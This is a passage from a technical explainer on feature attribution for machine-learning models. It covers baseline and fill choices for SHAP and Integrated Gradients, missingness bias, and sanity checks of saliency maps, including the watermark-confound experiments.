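Filling in the mean compares the applicant with someone who has an average income and is otherwise the same. For a linear model, averaging over random picks gives the same result, because the model's average output equals its output at the average input. For other models, the two results can differ a lot. Suppose a bank rejects everyone who owes more than $30,000, the average debt is $20,000, and one applicant in five is over the limit. Filling in the average debt never leads to a rejection, while random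 picks lead to one a fifth of the time. In a yes-or-no column, the mean may also be a value that no applicant has, such as 0.4 where 1 means smoker and 0 means non-smoker.

Matched picks show what the model would output on average if the bank knew everything about her except her income. If she is 45 and has large savings, her income is probably high, so learning the exact figure adds little.

### Replacements for part of a photograph

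Image methods have their own list of fills, and each one changes what the score means.

| Fill | What the score compares the photograph with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The same scene with a black region | Black is also the colour of real objects |
| Average colour, usually grey | The same scene with a grey region | The region has sharp edges |
| Blur | The same scene without fine detail there | Some of the content remains |
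| Random noise | The same scene with a meaningless pattern there | Noise has a texture of its own |
| Generated fill | Other scenes that fit the visible part | A second model decides what fits |

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) see no clear justification for treating any of the usual fills as true absence. Even after blurring whole photographs, they could roughly tell what many showed, so a blurred region may still influence the prediction. "Zero" is also ambiguous, because many image networks first subtract the average colour, which makes zero represent grey instead of black.

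The average applicant is a natural baseline because someone refused a loan may well ask why she scored lower than most people. A black rectangle is a less natural baseline for a photograph of a dog, because nobody asks why the photograph scores higher for "dog" than the rectangle does. This gives tables an advantage in interpreting the score, but the arithmetic is the same for both kinds of data.

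### A black pixel and a black baseline

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients shares a weakness with gradient times input. It gives a black pixel a score of zero, however much the pixel affects the model's output, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$.

In a picture with only two pixels, one shows a black cat ($x_1 = 0$) and the other a white sofa ($x_2 = 1$). A detector for dark things on light backgrounds computes $f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - x_1)\,x_2$, which equals 1 for this picture.

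| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the cat | Score of the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In every row the scores add up to the change in output, so completeness can't be used to choose between rows. Occlusion and SHAP with a black fill also can't measure the effect of black pixels, since replacing black with black changes nothing.

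The same thing happens in a table, where an applicant with exactly the average income scores zero for income if the average applicant is the baseline. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider this correct in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, because an average value cannot explain why an output differs from the average. A loan officer can read the zero that way, but someone looking at the heat map of the cat is likely to conclude that the network ignored the cat.

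### Two columns with the same content

The choice between random and matched picks matters most when columns are correlated. Suppose a model has two inputs and uses only one, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both have a mean of zero. The table shows the expected output for each set of known columns.

| Known columns | Random picks | Matched picks |
|---|---|---|
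| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $x_1$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

With random picks, $x_1$ raises the output by its full value whether it enters before or after the copy, and the copy adds nothing, so the Shapley values are $(x_1, 0)$. With matched picks, knowing either column gives the value of the other, so whichever enters first receives all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives $(x_1/2, x_1/2)$.

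The effect is smaller when the correlation is weaker. If both columns follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the unused column receives a credit of $\rho x_2 / 2$ under matched picks. When the correlation is 0.5 and both values are 1, a quarter of the credit goes to the unused column.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal values $(x_1, 0)$ with an argument about causes. They distinguish a person's real income from the number in the model's input slot. To learn what the slot contributes, one has to set it to a value and leave the other slots alone, because changing a number in a computer doesn't change the person's savings. Datta and colleagues had argued along similar lines, and Sundararajan and Najmi objected that conditional values can credit a feature the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with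 conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations too.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional values, as do Aas and colleagues. Random picks combine values that never occur together, and a model's output on such rows may be arbitrary, so two models that agree on every realistic input can receive different marginal explanations. Frye and colleagues also compared both kinds of value with literal removal. They used ten yes-or-no columns about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of columns. The average gain in accuracy from adding a column agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten.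 This shows that conditional values track how informative a column is, which is different from how one particular forest uses it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They use a model of loan defaults to support marginal values. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But the model was a logistic regression, whose log odds are linear in the columns, so a column's marginal value is exactly the change in log odds from setting that column to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values measure, and its result was almost certain in advance.

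Chen and colleagues argue for conditional values using the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited the ignored ones. The researchers achieved much the same with marginal values after switching to a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting this second regression took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

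An applicant who wants to change her score needs marginal values, since changing a column that the model ignores would not help her. An auditor may prefer conditional values. Chen and colleagues found that conditional values gave body mass index some credit in a mortality model that did not use it, because it correlates with columns such as waist size. The same effect could reveal that a lender's model depends on race through other columns.

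Attempts at a compromise need extra information. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a diagram of which features cause which. If both columns have a common cause, the values equal the marginal ones, and if each column influences the other, they equal the conditional ones. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) keep the random picks but discard any combination that a classifier labels unrealistic. They report that their method depends less on correlations than conditional values do. When one column is an exact copy of the other, however, the filter leaves only the rows in which both agree, and the credit again splits in half. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still called the choice "a source of controversy".

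This dilemma is especially severe for images because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. Replacement values matched to the rest of the image spread the credit over pixels that the network may hardly use, while random values produce images unlike any real photograph.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

An off-distribution input is one unlike anything the model was trained on. For example, replacing a 20-year-old applicant's years of employment with those of a random applicant may give her 30 years in work. A photograph with grey holes is the image equivalent. In either case, the training data don't determine what the model should output. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label pictures with many black pixels "dog". The SHAP scores for a photograph of a dog would then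 partly reflect the classifier's reaction to the black pixels. Taufiq and colleagues report that researchers have also exploited this weakness to build tabular models that use sensitive columns without this showing in their explanations.

Frye and colleagues demonstrated the fault on a table of 20 columns and 10,000 rows. In 99 per cent of the rows, all the values were close to 0 or all were close to 1. The rest were outliers, with five columns close to one of these values and fifteen close to the other. A tree-based detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should give the five odd columns the highest scores. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values failed because mixing a row of zeros with a row of ones creates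 an outlier, so the detector reacts to the mixing.

Removing a feature probably causes more trouble in images than in tables. Realistic photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so covering part of a photograph nearly always produces an off-distribution image. In a table, many rows remain plausible after a value is replaced, such as an applicant with slightly more savings. Image networks also respond to edges and textures, and a grey square adds edges of its own, while substituting an average income adds nothing comparable to a row. LIME makes this worse by hiding about half the patches at once.

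Another experiment by Frye and colleagues suggests that the difference still depends more on correlation than on the type of data. They measured the gap between the expected output given only some of the features and the output on the complete input. This error cannot reach zero, because the missing features affect the output, but a better estimate of the conditional expectation lowers it. The table compares random picks with a network trained to estimate this expectation directly.

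| Data | Features | Error with random picks | Error with direct estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 10 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 30% |
| Census income | 13 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 27% |
| Abalone | 8 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 69% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 73% |

The reduction was largest for the images, but it was nearly as large for a table of eight shellfish measurements. Seven of those measurements are lengths and weights, which rise and fall together.

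### Measuring missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for the way a fill distorts a model's predictions. They tested ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and a small vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so software can leave out the hidden squares instead of painting over them.

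ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", when half of each photograph was blacked out at random. Its new predictions were already mostly unrelated to the original ones when a quarter was black. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, so the loss of important content cannot fully explain the change. Average grey and random colours had much the same effect as black. Blur did less damage, perhaps because it preserves some of the content. The transformer with dropped tokens mostly kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

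The bias also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring squares for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists of top squares agreed hardly more than random lists would. LIME's ranking also did no better than a random one in a deletion test, which hides the top squares and checks whether the prediction changes. This result is ambiguous because the test blacks out the squares, which causes the same bias.

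For the transformer, LIME's lists agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour. The deletion test is stronger evidence, since deleting the features ranked highest by the transformer's own explanations changed its predictions faster than following random explanations did. Dropping tokens may also create unfamiliar inputs, but training the transformer on incomplete photographs barely changed its behaviour. The same training greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50, but it also produced a different network, so an explanation of the retrained network may not apply to the original.

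Transformers are not immune. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out squares in brain scans and found that a vision transformer leaned towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. Their measure compares how often the model predicts each class $c$ before and after the removal:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P_{\text{altered}}(c)\,\log \frac{P_{\text{altered}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

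They also tested XGBoost, a popular method for building collections of decision trees, on medical tables. The figures below are for one image collection and one table.

| Treatment of missing features | Images, vision transformer | Table, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Black squares or column means | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| The model's own way of skipping them | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Correction of the outputs (MCal) | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

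If a model predicted two classes equally often before the removal, a bias of 0.170 would mean a split of about 78 to 22 afterwards, and 0.102 a split of about 72 to 28. The bias is smaller for the tabular data, but not by much. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values doubled the bias, even though it might seem the cleanest form of removal. Skipping the hidden squares helped the transformer much less here than in the ImageNet experiment.

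These figures probably overstate the fault. When most of a patient's data is missing, a good model would predict the most common diagnosis more often, and the measure counts this as bias. The objection is weaker for ImageNet, where the classes are about equally common.

MCal, the correction in the last row, leaves the model unchanged and applies one linear formula to its outputs. Sridhar and colleagues fit the formula so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the intact ones. This takes little compute, and it improved LIME and SHAP on brain scans by their own measures. But the formula is fitted to match the original prediction even when the altered scan no longer shows the tumour and the prediction should change. The resulting explanation also describes the corrected model rather than the original one.

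### Fills from a second model

A generative model can replace a hidden region with something that suits the rest of the picture. This is the image version of matched picks. When Frye and colleagues used such a model to fill in missing pixels of handwritten digits, the error in their experiment fell from 0.045 to 0.026, compared with a drop from 0.034 to 0.030 on the census table. The digit explanations also showed the pen strokes more clearly, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

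The fill depends on what the second model has learned. Suppose every horse photograph in a collection carries a watermark, and the classifier relies on the watermark alone. If software hides the watermark, a good generator will restore it because the rest of the image shows a horse. The prediction then stays the same, so occlusion gives the watermark a score of zero. SHAP would split the credit between the horse and the watermark, as it did with the copied column. A poor generator might leave the watermark out and accidentally reveal that the classifier relies on it. Anyone reading the heat map therefore has to judge the generator as well as the classifier.

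### Revealing features gradually

Reveal-IG, which Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, published in June 2026, changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows. It starts from a wide range of possible values for each feature and narrows the range until it closes in on the actual input. If $q_\theta$ is the distribution of possible inputs and $\theta_i$ the settings for feature $i$, the score is

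$$a_i = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta_i}\, d\theta_i, \qquad G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\theta}[f(z)]$$

For an image, the settings are the centre and the spread of each colour value. A pixel whose colour matches the starting point can still receive a score because its spread shrinks. For a table, the method gives more and more weight to the values in each column that are near the applicant's own.

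Murphy and Shrestha tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three tabular datasets. The image test adds and removes the pixels with the highest positive scores. The tabular test reveals columns in order of their scores and checks whether the output moves in the right direction. Higher figures are better in both tests, but only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Data | Reveal-IG | Best rival |
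|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.234 | 0.104 (Guided IG) |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.495 | 0.269 (Blur-IG) |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.973 | 1.010 (KernelSHAP) |
| California house prices | 2.183 | 2.348 (KernelSHAP) |
| Wine quality | 1.438 | 1.505 (KernelSHAP) |

The gains are clearly larger on images. This may be partly because the image test included only gradient methods and variants of Integrated Gradients, such as Guided IG and Blur-IG. Only the tabular test included KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression. Yet even ordinary Integrated Gradients, with a score of 2.229, did slightly better than Reveal-IG on house prices. Reveal-IG did better on stability, ranking first on two tables and second on the third.

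It takes about seven times as long as Integrated Gradients on a photograph and roughly 1,000 times as long on the bicycle table. It also varies each pixel or column independently, so it still runs the model on noisy photographs and unrealistic combinations of column values.

### Explaining without altered inputs

DFAX avoids the problem by never altering an input. Li and Ting (2025), who propose the method in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, require that an explanation come entirely from real data. To score a feature, DFAX measures how common its value is among inputs the model puts in the same class as the one being explained, then subtracts how common that value is among all other inputs. An approved applicant's high savings, for example, get a high score if high savings are frequent among approved applicants and rare among rejected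 ones. The method needs only a list of past predictions and doesn't run the model again.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten data sets by hiding features and then restoring the top-scored ones first, which should quickly bring back the original prediction. DFAX averaged 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the best rival. The gains were not consistently larger for either tables or images. They were 0.30 on a table of 314 genes, 0.21 on handwritten digits and 0.07 on small pictures of clothing, while on a diabetes table DFAX was slightly behind.

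Both image collections contain small, centred pictures, so a given pixel has roughly the same meaning in each picture. In ordinary photographs, a particular brightness at row 112, column 80 is probably about as common in pictures of dogs as in pictures of anything else, so DFAX would have little information to use.

DFAX is also true to the data in an extreme sense. If a model uses one column and ignores an exact copy of it, DFAX gives both columns the same score, because it uses only their values and the model's past predictions. DFAX builds its explanations only from real inputs, but Li and Ting tested them by replacing features with random noise, which creates the kind of input the method was designed to avoid.

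## Faithful explanations and explanations that only look right

An explanation method produces a bar chart or a heat map, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a hospital has a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, most of the patients with pneumonia were too weak to leave their beds, so staff X-rayed them with a portable machine, which prints a small "P" in the corner of each image. The classifier relies on the P and hardly uses the lungs.

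A radiologist gets two heat maps for the same patient's X-ray. One highlights the letter P, which marks images from portable machines, and the other highlights a cloudy patch in the left lung. The classifier relies on the P, so the first map is faithful, although it looks like a mistake. If she trusts the lung map, which is false but makes medical sense, she will approve a classifier that fails once the hospital replaces its portable machines. Studying the lung map more closely won't help her, because a faithful map of a good classifier would look the same.

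For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. Anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also rule out comparisons with human annotations, such as checking how much of a heat map falls inside a doctor's outline of the diseased area. The map of the P would score poorly on that test.

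If an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is only weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier made its predictions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because people want an explanation to help them understand a decision, not to persuade them that it was correct.

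### Why outlines look convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, using no model and no training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared its output with heat maps of an ImageNet network and found some of them strikingly similar. In a photograph of a bird, the edges fall on the beak, the wing and the feet, so a viewer can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by these parts. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias.

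Part of the resemblance comes from the way convolutional networks work. Adebayo and colleagues analyse the smallest possible case, a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

where $q$ runs over $p$ and its eight neighbours, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight for the step from $p$ to $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the filter's response at $q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In an evenly coloured area, all nine positions respond alike, so every pixel there has the same gradient. The gradient changes only near an edge. The map therefore shows outlines even if the filter's weights are random.

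Multiplying gradients by the input also keeps the input image visible in the explanation. If the image is a white digit on a black background, and black is 0, even completely random gradients produce a speckled digit on an empty background.

Multiplying by the input can mislead with tables too, even though they have no outlines. The loan applicant from the worked example has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 5 years in her job. With three weights drawn at random from the same normal distribution, gradient times input gives income the longest bar about 83 per cent of the time, because 40 is the largest number. A loan officer would find that result sensible. Measuring each value from its column's average, in units of the column's usual spread, removes this effect, but then the applicant's most unusual value tends to get the longest bar, which also looks sensible.

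A bar chart can also mislead by agreeing with what an expert already believes. Suppose the loan model relies on age and ignores years in the job. Because the two are correlated, SHAP with matched picks would still give years in the job some of the credit. A loan officer who thinks a steady job should matter would have no reason to question the chart. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences. They also cite work by Kaur and colleagues showing that even experts trust explanations too much.

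### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that don't depend on anyone's judgement of how a saliency map looks. Later researchers have criticised both the tests and the conclusions, but most of the debate starts from their paper.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, block by block from the output backwards, drawing a new map at each step until all 17 blocks were random. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

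The other test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. A network can still learn such labels by memorising every picture. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to get over 95 per cent of the shuffled training labels right, although the networks did no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a network trained on shuffled diagnoses gives the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the true diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

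They compared the maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which check whether the maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance, once with the plus and minus signs and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Guided backpropagation, one of the methods they tested, computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each step, which gives clean, detailed pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these pictures by the coarse Grad-CAM map.

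| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stays visible, signs change | Digit stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

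Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the measure kept the signs of the values. The rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but without signs it stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird after several blocks had been randomised. Even a method that passes can still show familiar shapes. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the SmoothGrad map of the randomised network resembles the output of a noisy edge detector.

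### Why some maps ignore the last layers

The last layers of a network determine whether it outputs "cat" or "dog", so a map that doesn't depend on them cannot explain that choice. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that replace the ordinary gradient calculation with their own rules. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output, dividing it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. Seven of the eight, including LRP with its most common settings, produced maps that hardly depended on the later layers.

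In several of these methods, this happens because each step multiplies by a table of non-negative numbers. Suppose a network has two neurons per layer, and each neuron passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 per cent to the other neuron in that layer. The explanation for "cat" starts entirely at the first neuron, and the explanation for "dog" starts entirely at the second.

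| Steps back | Shares for "cat" | Shares for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

After three steps the two explanations are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of such multiplications nearly always converge this way. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

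DeepLIFT, the only one of the eight methods that didn't fail, lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason: it repeatedly removes negative gradients. The plain gradient and methods such as LIME don't have this problem.

### Signs and black pixels

Some of the apparent failures came from the way the tests compared the maps. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an early version of the work by Adebayo and colleagues, which had found that Integrated Gradients maps of digits barely changed after randomisation. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST picture are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels a score of exactly zero for any network, so two maps of the same picture agree on most pixels. Even two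 lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are set to zero in the same places.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply to about 0.4. They then multiplied the same digits by pairs of random lists and got an average correlation of 0.42, so multiplying by the input explains nearly all of the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. This shows that Integrated Gradients does depend on the network's weights. But many heat maps show only the size of each score, so a person looking at one can't see that the signs changed.

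The multiplication also affects images and text differently. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran Integrated Gradients with and without it. On images, leaving it out cut the SSIM between the original and randomised maps by almost half. On a text classifier, the explanations changed after randomisation either way. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is a sum over that list, in which positive and negative values largely cancel. The pixels of a photograph keep their separate positions, so the photograph remains visible in the map.

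### Tasks with a different right answer

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of pictures. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method is perfectly faithful. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since the object is usually alone and in the middle.

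They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use only part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. For the same picture, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed both tests.

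These results come from example maps rather than similarity scores over many pictures, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model. They don't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because training on a new task can change the early layers as well as the late ones, and guided backpropagation may respond to the early layers but not to the final choice between classes. It could then correctly show that a network has learned to disregard baboons, yet give nearly the same map for "espresso" as for "banana".

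### How noise gets a good score

The tests also have trouble ranking the methods that pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that SSIM rewards noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. The test reads this as a great change and gives the method a top score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

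Randomising from the output backwards also destroys less than one might expect. The lower layers still have their learned weights, and if they don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no random layer above them can recover it. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Under Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of signals is at least four times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most an 8 per cent chance of overtaking a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a copy of each signal around a layer. Randomising one layer of such a network left its outputs strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly have changed either.

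Binder and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they replaced the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how fast the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. This doesn't prove their ranking correct, because covering parts of a picture is also a flawed test, as the experiments on missingness bias showed. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test.

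Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. If $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's scores, $e$ the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the random network, the result is

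$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Under this second version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below maps of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1, and all three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The repaired tests usually did better than the original, but none is reliable enough to settle a close ranking.

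### What a pass or a failure proves

A pass shows that the map depends in some way on the part of the model that the test changed, but not that the dependence is the right one. One could calculate a number from a network's weights, use it to seed a random-number generator and draw the output as a heat map. Any change in the weights would give a completely different map, so this method would pass, although it explains nothing. Established methods can also pass after a small change. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds a step in which the possible labels compete for each pixel, and gradient times input and LRP both pass with it.

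Researchers sometimes conclude too much when an explanation passes a randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new image network and reports that its explanation maps change greatly when a layer's weights are randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but that conclusion does not follow from the test.

A failure is strong evidence against a method when the map stays the same although the prediction has changed completely. When the two maps are only similar, the method may be at fault, but it is also possible that the model still works much as before, that the correct map is the same for both models, or that the similarity measure ignored the signs of the map's values. According to Hedström and colleagues, the maps from all ten methods they tested changed to some degree, so all ten, including guided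 backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no test.

An analyst can also run both tests on tabular models. The gradient of the linear loan model passes the first test automatically, because it consists of the weights. A collection of decision trees has no layers to randomise, but an analyst can shuffle the outcomes of past loans, retrain the trees and compare the bar charts. Passing either test would prove as little about an explanation of a tabular model as it does about an explanation of an image model.

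Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model or kind of input instead of looking for one that is always faithful. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still described it as "an open validation problem".

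### The watermark experiment

Heat maps have one famous success in finding a spurious feature. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier that distinguished horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, so they concluded that LRP had revealed what the classifier relied on. But a watermark has bright letters and sharp edges, which a map might highlight even if the classifier didn't rely on them.

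In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues separated the two explanations. Using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, they trained convolutional networks in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had one, so the watermark gave no information about the animal. The third setting had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks per setting, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points.

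Accuracy here is the chance that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. On pictures like those in the confounded networks' training data, the watermark alone would give an accuracy of 0.80, and these networks scored 0.92. They scored only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on both kinds of pictures. The confounded networks had clearly learned to use the watermark, and a faithful explanation should show this.

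Clark and colleagues then explained every test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark area by the average absolute score over the whole picture. In all three settings, this ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one. It was highest for the networks trained without any watermarked pictures.

The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio ($R^2$) was explained by whether the picture had a watermark, and how much by whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting. The last column shows what happened when the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark. Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, and the two forms of LRP differ in how they treat negative contributions.

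| Method | Watermark in the picture | Confounded or balanced training | Score of the watermarked area, colour code reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | Still raised |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | Mostly lowered |
| GradientSHAP | 63% | 2% | Lowered |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | Lowered |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | Still raised |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% | Still raised |
| Raw pixel values | 51% | 0% | Lowered |

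All five methods behaved much like the edge detector or the raw pixel values, neither of which uses the network. The network may well have used the watermark in Lapuschkin and colleagues' map as a shortcut, but the map would probably have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in images of horses and cars.

Reversing the colour code should not change the explanations, because the pictures look the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. The Integrated Gradients maps probably changed because of the baseline. If the baseline stays at 0 when the code is reversed, it changes from black to white, so bright pixels now score close to zero, which is the same problem as with the black cat and the white sofa. A map can therefore miss a spurious feature just because the feature's colour is close to the baseline.

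The 2 to 3 per cent figures may make the methods look slightly worse than they are, because they apparently include pictures without a watermark, for which no difference between the settings would be expected. But Clark and colleagues also found the confounded and balanced settings hard to tell apart on watermarked pictures alone, except with LRP-αβ. Dropping the signs is a more serious limitation. If half the pixels in a logo raise the "dog" score and half lower it, the logo may have no overall effect, yet every pixel counts as important. Adding the signed scores over the watermark might separate the settings better. The experiment also used only one type of network and did not include LIME or occlusion.

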